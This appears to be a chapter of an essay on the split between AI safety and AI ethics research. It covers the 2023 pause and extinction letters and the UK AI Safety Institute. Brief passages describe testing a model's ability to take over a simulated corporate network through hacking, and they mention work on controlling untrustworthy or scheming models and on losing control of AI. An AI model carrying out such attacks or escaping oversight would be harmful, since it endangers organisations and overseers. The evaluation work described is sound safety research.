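Companies paid researchers in both fields, but Open Philanthropy became the main private funder of safety, while Ford, MacArthur and similar foundations paid for independent work on ethics. Researchers in the two fields also disagreed early on. In June 2016, the month "Concrete Problems" appeared, Crawford wrote in the New York Times that worries about superintelligence were a distraction from the discrimination that existing systems caused.

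### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter in response 22 March, but the letter became public on 28 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs did not stop promptly. The labs and independent experts would use the pause to write safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The letter also asked for regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research.

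The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" combined concerns from AI ethics and AI safety. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether they should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The first work it cited was "Stochastic Parrots".

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in its first report, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The total eventually passed 30,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and that people maliciously added names. The institute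 then began checking signatures.

Several researchers whom FLI had cited objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not even use those to compare models. Mitchell also said the letter's priorities would benefit FLI's supporters. Musk's foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, less than three weeks before the letter came out.

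DAIR (2023) published a reply by the four listed authors of "Stochastic Parrots" on 31 March. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the danger came from companies, and talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines. They accused FLI of ignoring three current harms:

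- exploitation of workers and theft of data to make the products;
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages public information;
- the concentration of power in a few hands.

They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants subject to automated border controls, to have a say in what companies build.

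The charge that FLI's letter ignored current harms was too broad. FLI had asked for ways to identify synthetic media and had written that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. But the letter contained nothing about the workers who label data for low pay or the artists whose work trained the models. Both sides supported watermarks and holding developers accountable for harm, and their main disagreement was about why regulation was needed.

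No leading AI company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not promise to pause for six months.

### The extinction statement

The second letter came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang had founded the year before. Hendrycks had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy had given the centre about $5 million. Its staff do technical research, lend computing power to other safety researchers and run courses for newcomers.

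On 30 May 2023 the centre published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Bengio also signed the statement, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed too, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023), but LeCun, then at Meta, did not.

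Hendrycks kept the statement short to unite people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts were worried. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. A researcher might hide her fear of extinction because she expects her colleagues to laugh, but she can stop hiding it if hundreds of them sign the same sentence. In *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks told ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

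The extinction statement's brevity weakened it, because Altman could sign it and carry on as before. The pause letter had demanded something that would have hurt the signatories' businesses. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility in its headline that the statement was a marketing ploy, since warning that your product could end humanity also implies that it is very powerful. This suspicion is reasonable for company heads, but it does not fit Hinton, who had given up his job, or Bengio, who was a professor. Altman had also written about the dangers before OpenAI had a product to sell.

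### Newspapers and ministers

Coverage of the pause letter first focused on Musk and the other famous signatories. Within days, reporters had turned to the false signatures and to the researchers who rejected FLI's use of their work. After the extinction statement, they mostly wrote about how odd it was for executives to warn of a technology they were building. They had little else to dispute, because the statement proposed no policy and cited no research.

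On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act publicly replied to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit on it. The evidence that the letter influenced the British government is weaker. The government announced its £100 million AI taskforce on 24 April, less than a month after the letter, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also given it reasons to act.

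Senior figures in several governments took notice of the extinction statement. Within two days, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, assured the public that his government was looking carefully at the risk. A week later he announced that Britain would host a summit, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament. According to *Big bang, low bar*, officials in the White House were also discussing existential risk.

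This interest probably predated the statement. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before it came out, and the government's account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. The White House had called in the heads of four AI companies on 4 May. The statement made it safer for a minister to repeat the fear in public, because he could cite prize-winning scientists. Company heads could make their case to ministers in private, with or without a letter, but "Stochastic Parrots" came from researchers who did not have that access.

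### Safety on whose terms?

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" Nelson had led the White House science office when it produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lazar and Nelson argued that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because its dangers also depend on the institutions that build and use it. They also argued that no group of experts should decide alone which harms count or whose values a machine should follow.

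If a hospital uses a program to choose which patients to treat first, and the program follows the hospital's instructions perfectly, engineers would call it aligned. A patient at the bottom of the list might still fairly object to those instructions, and better engineering would not resolve the objection.

Safety researchers can reply that choosing good values democratically achieves little if nobody can make a machine follow them. Some have also tried to let the public choose the values. In October 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the results. This answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic designed the exercise and remained free to ignore the outcome. Lazar and Nelson's point about who decides matters more as AI companies grow, and technical research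 cannot settle that question.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Émile P. Torres went further in a 2024 article, published in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Shazeda Ahmed's study of the safety community. They argued that a group of linked ideologies drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. They called the group TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a belief in spreading through space and merging with machines, and rationalism is the outlook of the community around LessWrong.

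Gebru and Torres traced these ideas to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres saw the same interest in ranking and improving minds among people who hope that superintelligence will bring utopia. In their account, these people also fear extinction, because a machine powerful enough to create a utopia could destroy humanity, and they conclude that they must build it first.

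*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, applies the argument to racism. It cites Hinton's remark that digital minds are "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", and argues that those who rank harms this way are deciding whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

Much of the history is right. Nick Bostrom came from the Extropians' mailing list, and the same donors and forums connect several of the groups. But an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. The label also covers people who want opposite things, such as Ray Kurzweil, who welcomes the singularity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development. It also does not explain why Hinton, who was not part of these movements, became afraid.

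Gebru and Torres also argued, independently of the history of eugenics, that a system meant to do everything has no definite set of conditions to test, unlike a bridge or a medical scanner, which engineers can test because they know what it is for. They therefore recommended building AI for specific purposes. Eric Drexler had earlier come to a similar preference for limited systems while working at the Future of Humanity Institute.

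### Does fear of extinction distract people from present harm?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The charge that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present risks is partly a factual claim, so evidence can test it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, about its current harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In two of the experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their effects would be.

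Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about current harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than extinction.

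This is good evidence against the idea that alarming news makes ordinary readers care less about discrimination. But survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while ministers and foundations have to divide limited time and money among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction between individual attention and institutional agendas, and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

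*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the charge into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, gives technology executives more influence and lets companies avoid blame for current harms. Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that companies worry a great deal about current harms because these damage their brands. They concede that talk of extinction can distract if it concerns only systems that do not exist and plays down present harm. Risto Uuk works for FLI, so he has a stake in the answer.

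Funding for AI ethics continued after the letters. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years; in 2021 it had given $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public. Twitter cut its ethics team in November 2022 and Microsoft did so in early March 2023, before either letter. None of this shows how much ethics researchers would have received if the letters had never appeared.

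Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). They overtook ethics papers, which rose from 318 (4.6 per cent) to 1,213 (6.0 per cent) over the same period. However, the ethics share fell to 4.2 per cent at the mainstream machine-learning and language conferences.

The charge of distraction is weak when applied to the public or to research as a whole. It is more plausible for governments, because a few officials set the agenda and company heads can reach them directly, but nobody has yet measured the effect there.

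### How far apart the fields are

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classified each by its vocabulary: 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. They then mapped the collaborations of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one field.

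If people in the two groups had chosen collaborators at random, the figure would have been about half, so the separation is real. But the published percentages for safety, for ethics and overall are consistent with one another only if the calculation leaves out authors with a mixed record, who make up 51 per cent of the network. A few shared keywords were enough to classify someone as "mixed", so many of these authors may not have worked seriously in both fields. Even so, leaving them out would make the gap look wider.

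Roytburg and Miller also found that a few well-connected authors connect the two fields. The top 5 per cent by number of co-authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so most of this dependence on a few people would exist without any divide. The length of the chains is better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

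Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers write about the other field. They gave each of 3,536 papers one score for how directly it discusses the other field and another for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. The scores produce four kinds of engagement:

| Kind | Discusses the other field | Combines their ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
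| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Much | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Much | Much | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Much | Little | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot be used to tell whether it was deliberate. Someone who writes about a bug in a neural network usually has no reason to mention racial discrimination, and most papers in any two neighbouring fields would probably score the same way. Open hostility was rare in both fields, though more common in ethics papers (1.5 per cent) than in safety papers (0.3 per cent).

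An AI model assigned the scores, and the two researchers checked 272 of the papers. At first their scores agreed modestly with the model's, at 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures are not a fully independent check.

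Silva found that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of this difference comes from her definitions, which usually class work on social bias as ethics. Only 28 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, although these subjects feature most in the field's public warnings. Her count leaves out forums and company websites, where safety researchers often publish such work.

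### Signs of a narrower gap

The two sides have sometimes worked together since 2023. In October of that year FLI and Encode Justice, a youth group that had campaigned against biased algorithms, published a letter calling for the United States to license AI and so address both current harms and future threats. Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also brings the two sides together. Most participants in the survey by Bo and colleagues, who questioned 93 researchers and interviewed 17, came from the association's 2026 conference. Researchers from all backgrounds wanted more evidence of how AI affects people, but technical researchers valued studies of people less and collaborated less often outside their discipline. Since most of these researchers had chosen to attend a joint conference, the rest of the profession may be more divided.

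The subjects of AI ethics and AI safety research are also converging. Ethics conferences now publish papers on how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, once a safety topic, and researchers in both fields study how to learn people's values. Kasirzadeh has proposed a way to connect the two fields' concerns. Besides a sudden takeover by a machine, she describes an "accumulative" existential risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

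AI ethics and AI safety have moved closer in subject matter and in a few institutions. Studies of collaboration and engagement don't show whether researchers from the two fields work together more than they did before 2023, because they combine several years of papers into one figure. Some problems need both kinds of expertise. For example, filters that stop a chatbot from producing abuse can wrongly flag harmless sentences in African American English, and a safety team that measures only how much abuse the filters block would miss these errors.

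## The UK's AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley Park summit

In June 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth joined Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to chair a new taskforce on AI. He found one researcher there with experience of the most advanced models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join that April. Within five months Britain had held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Many of the people involved came from the universities, companies and nonprofits where the AI safety field had developed.

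### How the taskforce turned to safety

The UK government's press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, set out plans by Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". Its main purpose at first was to give Britain its own capability in systems like ChatGPT and to spread their use through the economy. Sunak and Donelan modelled it on the taskforce that had obtained the country's COVID-19 vaccines, and planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. Safety was a secondary aim, which mattered largely because businesses and the public would not adopt a technology they distrusted.

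Sunak's priorities changed over the next two months. In May he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at Downing Street (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). Their companies later promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Hogarth, who was appointed to lead the taskforce on 18 June, had just written an essay for the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before an autumn summit. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November other officials in the department took over the work of finding uses for AI in public services.

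In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement of 30 May. He warned that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" people could lose control of AI completely. He told the public not to lose sleep over this and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had a duty to act because the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He also said the £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety, although in April he had announced it as funding for infrastructure and procurement.

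Sunak did not want to regulate quickly. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At the time, only AI companies were testing their models. Sunak compared this to pupils marking their own homework, and he wanted the government to learn to test the models itself.

### Who moved into government

Hogarth's progress reports record where the new staff came from. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed its first recruits and advisers in September, and Hogarth (2024) announced more in *AI Safety Institute* in February.

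| Person | Came from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | Oxford | Research director for societal impacts |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Helped plan the research for the first six months |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | Research director |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, earlier GovAI | Chief technology officer from 2024 |
| Ollie Ilott | 10 Downing Street | Director of the taskforce |
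| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center, earlier OpenAI | Advisory board |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | Advisory board |

Other researchers came from Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety, Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models. Redwood and the Center for AI Safety also became partners of the taskforce. So did a team at RAND, an American research institute, and ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Open Philanthropy had given money to all four organisations. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, and the Collective Intelligence Project were also partners.

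Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to more than 50 in September, 150 in November and 168 in January 2024. The measure left out knowledge of hospitals, courts or welfare offices, where people were already encountering AI systems. It also favoured applicants from the leading companies and the nonprofits that tested their models. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, was an exception. Hogarth announced her as a research director in October 2023, but by February 2024 they had agreed to find other ways of working together.

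### Politico's story and the question of influence

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of Politico published "How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". She linked the prime minister's new interest in extreme risks to effective altruism and to people in the technology industry who feared human extinction. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later cited her article in arguing that such fears had often distracted from enforcing existing laws against AI companies.

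The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, followed with a more detailed list of ties in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the advisory board and Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people launch start-ups. Its investors included Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. When it made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, he was working at OpenAI and sharing a house with Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was advising Christiano's organisation when the taskforce made that organisation's testing group a partner.

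The department did not answer The Citizens' questions. It had already said that Hogarth would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, and that everyone else would follow its normal rules on conflicts of interest. It did not explain how those rules applied to an advisory board member whose organisation was a partner.

The ties are real, but they do not show that anyone's advice changed a decision. In 2023 few people outside the companies and the safety nonprofits had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so any government that wanted such tests would have hired from the same small group. Three of the seven advisers announced in September worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Sunak, in his explanation, also gave more weight to the companies' warnings than to effective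 altruism. Clarke's critics and supporters could both accept that the group had influence in a broader sense, because its members had spent years working out which dangers to test for and the government adopted much of their list.

Sunak's later career has added to suspicions about the companies. He became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, a post discussed in ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs. He took the post more than a year after leaving office, so it is weak evidence about his motives in 2023.

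### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and I. J. Good broke codes during the Second World War. Kamala Harris, then America's vice-president, attended with Ursula von der Leyen, Elon Musk and the heads of the leading AI companies. Sunak also invited China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

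Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the non-binding declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries. The text also covers privacy, bias and human rights, but does not mention extinction.

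A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten governments and the European Union, but not China, met representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test new models before and after release. Hogarth later wrote that the companies had agreed to work with governments on such tests, and Sunak's government treated this as one of the summit's main results. The published statement is more cautious, with no deadline for companies to provide models and no penalty for refusing.

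Much of the criticism was about the guest list and the agenda. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter objecting that the organisers had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. In a speech in London during the summit, Harris asked whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts also complained that Sunak was concentrating on speculative catastrophes.

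In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill credited Sunak with bringing so many leaders together and riding out the controversy over China. He also observed that the event would have looked strange to anyone who did not believe that technology companies ruled the world. China's signature on the summit declaration was the most unusual achievement, because the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time. The signature was possible because the declaration required so little of its signatories.

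### How the institute works

The UK government published *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) during the summit. In it, Donelan quoted Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The institute's mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced systems, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

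The government also limited the institute's role. It is not a regulator, it does not declare any system safe, and it takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a system. It cannot force a company to hand over a model, fix a problem or cancel a launch. The founding paper acknowledged that the institute's research would depend on companies giving it access.

The AI Safety Institute set out several ways of testing a model. Its staff can give the model automated sets of questions, or have experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Agent tests give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a longer task to complete on its own. "Uplift" studies compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources. Suppose 20 per cent of volunteers can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 40 per cent of a second group can do it with a chatbot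 as well. The chatbot has doubled the success rate. If both groups scored 40 per cent, the chatbot's correct answers would be much less worrying, because people could have found them elsewhere.

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, at least in the conditions of the test, but finding nothing proves less, because a more skilled user might get better results from the same model. The government recognised this when it founded the institute, and made underestimated abilities one of the institute's research topics.

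Time's 2023 profile of Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, reported that it was unclear whether the taskforce had secured the access to their models that companies had promised. Hogarth announced in February 2024 that testing before release had begun, but two months later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country. By the end of 2024 access had improved, and the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

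By February 2024 the institute had hired 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May, counted more than 30 and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it tests. The institute had also publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until 2030, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute has since put its budget at £66 million a year. It also gets priority access to public supercomputers, so its staff can run long tests without asking a company for computing time.

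### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models already available to the public. The models could solve simple hacking exercises of the kind set for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two years later, the institute's staff were testing whether a model could take over a company's network.

In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the general public because of its hacking abilities. One part used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

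Real attackers also have to connect many such steps. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, starting with finding out what is on the network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

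Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the test gives only a rough measure of reliability. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended organisation. In another simulated attack, on industrial control equipment, the model got stuck in the office computers before reaching that equipment.

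Computing power also affects the result. In the institute's earlier tests on the same network, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many tokens an attacker can afford.

Despite these limits, the test was useful because governments and companies learned from it that one model could already carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, and the institute that ran it was not selling the model. But Anthropic alone had decided to restrict access. If it had released the model to everyone, the institute could only have published its findings.

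### The first wave of institutes

The United States announced its own institute during the week of the summit, and Japan established one in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all government bodies with technical staff, a clear mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their main work was testing, and the rest was research, technical standards and cooperation between governments and companies. The study also compared them with the European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act.

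| Body | Funding reported in 2024 | Main work | Can regulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million until 2030 | Testing, research, international coordination | No |
| US institute | $10 million for 2024–25 | Testing, standards | No |
| Japanese institute | Unclear | Testing, standards | No |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, testing | Yes |

The British figure is probably too low, since the government had promised annual funding on top of the original £100 million, but it is still much larger than the American figure. Britain could afford to do more research of its own, while the American institute belonged to an agency with long experience of setting standards.

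Araujo and colleagues chose these three institutes because they were similar, which partly explains why they share so many features. Their explanation is still convincing, because Britain's taskforce and summit came first and heavily influenced the other two institutes. They also report three criticisms of the model. An institute that specialises in safety may neglect fairness or economic competitiveness. It may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. It may also be less impartial because it relies on good relations with companies for access.

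Outsiders cannot easily test the last criticism. An institute that publishes a damaging result risks losing access to the company's next model, and it has no legal right to regain that access. A regulator with the power to demand models would not depend on companies' goodwill. Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that companies share more with a research partner than with an inspector, and that a small body of scientists can change its tests much faster than a regulator can change its rules.

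### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including one from China, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. But the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda and dropped "safety" from the summit's title.

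France shifted the emphasis much further away from safety. It called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote investment in French AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

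*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that company leaders were predicting human-level AI within a few years. Governments were discussing extreme risks less, even as developers claimed to be getting closer to systems that might pose them.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, organised around "people, planet and progress". One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Araujo and colleagues had expected developing countries to prefer an agenda that included health, education and agriculture. These priorities are reasonable for a country where many people have yet to benefit from AI. The summits' shift away from catastrophic risks made them relevant to more governments, but it left world leaders without a regular meeting devoted to the risks discussed at Bletchley.

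### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak wanted an international panel of experts on AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science, one product of the Bletchley summit that has kept to its original purpose. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations joined the report's advisory panel, and the British institute provides the report's secretariat.

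The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, summarises existing research and does not recommend policies. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. They cover deliberate misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses and threats to privacy. According to the report, experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and how soon that might happen.

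The comparison with the IPCC is only partly right. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to dismiss later. Bengio's experts have the final say over their text, which lets them publish faster and protects them from political bargaining, but no government has to accept their conclusions. The evidence on AI is also less settled. Climate scientists can check their models against long temperature records, while AI researchers often have to judge a danger from tests of systems that companies will soon replace.

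### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office.

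Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies technology and society, objected that this left a range of harms unaddressed. Other critics suspected that Britain wanted to please the Trump administration. Hogarth replied that the institute had focused on security from the start, and Kyle said its work would not change.

Hogarth's reply is only partly right. Most of the published tests had concerned weapons, hacking, safeguards and autonomous systems, and the institute kept those subjects. But the founding paper defined AI safety as covering social and economic harm as well as physical harm, and it named biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's first testing priorities. Hogarth himself had announced a research director for societal impacts in February 2024.

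When the government renamed the institute, it dropped the concerns most closely linked with AI ethics but kept those most closely linked with AI safety, including the fear of losing control of AI. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, with support from Canada, Amazon and Anthropic. It also continued its work on society in a narrower form. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with chatbots, to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive.

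### Britain still has no AI law

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, which would apply general principles such as fairness and transparency in their own areas. For example, a financial regulator would oversee a bank's lending program. No regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before a bank or hospital used it. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's government repeated the promise that July but did not introduce a bill.

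Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee focused on people's rights, including concerns about discrimination and privacy that the institute's remit no longer covered. Its recommendations do not bind the government.

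Sunak's argument for waiting was reasonable in 2023, when the government had almost no technical staff of its own. It is weaker now that the institute has spent three years testing models. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to examine models without writing detailed rules about how companies must build them. One objection is that companies might launch their products later in Britain, or not at all. Another is that companies might trust an institute with legal powers less, and share less confidential information with it.

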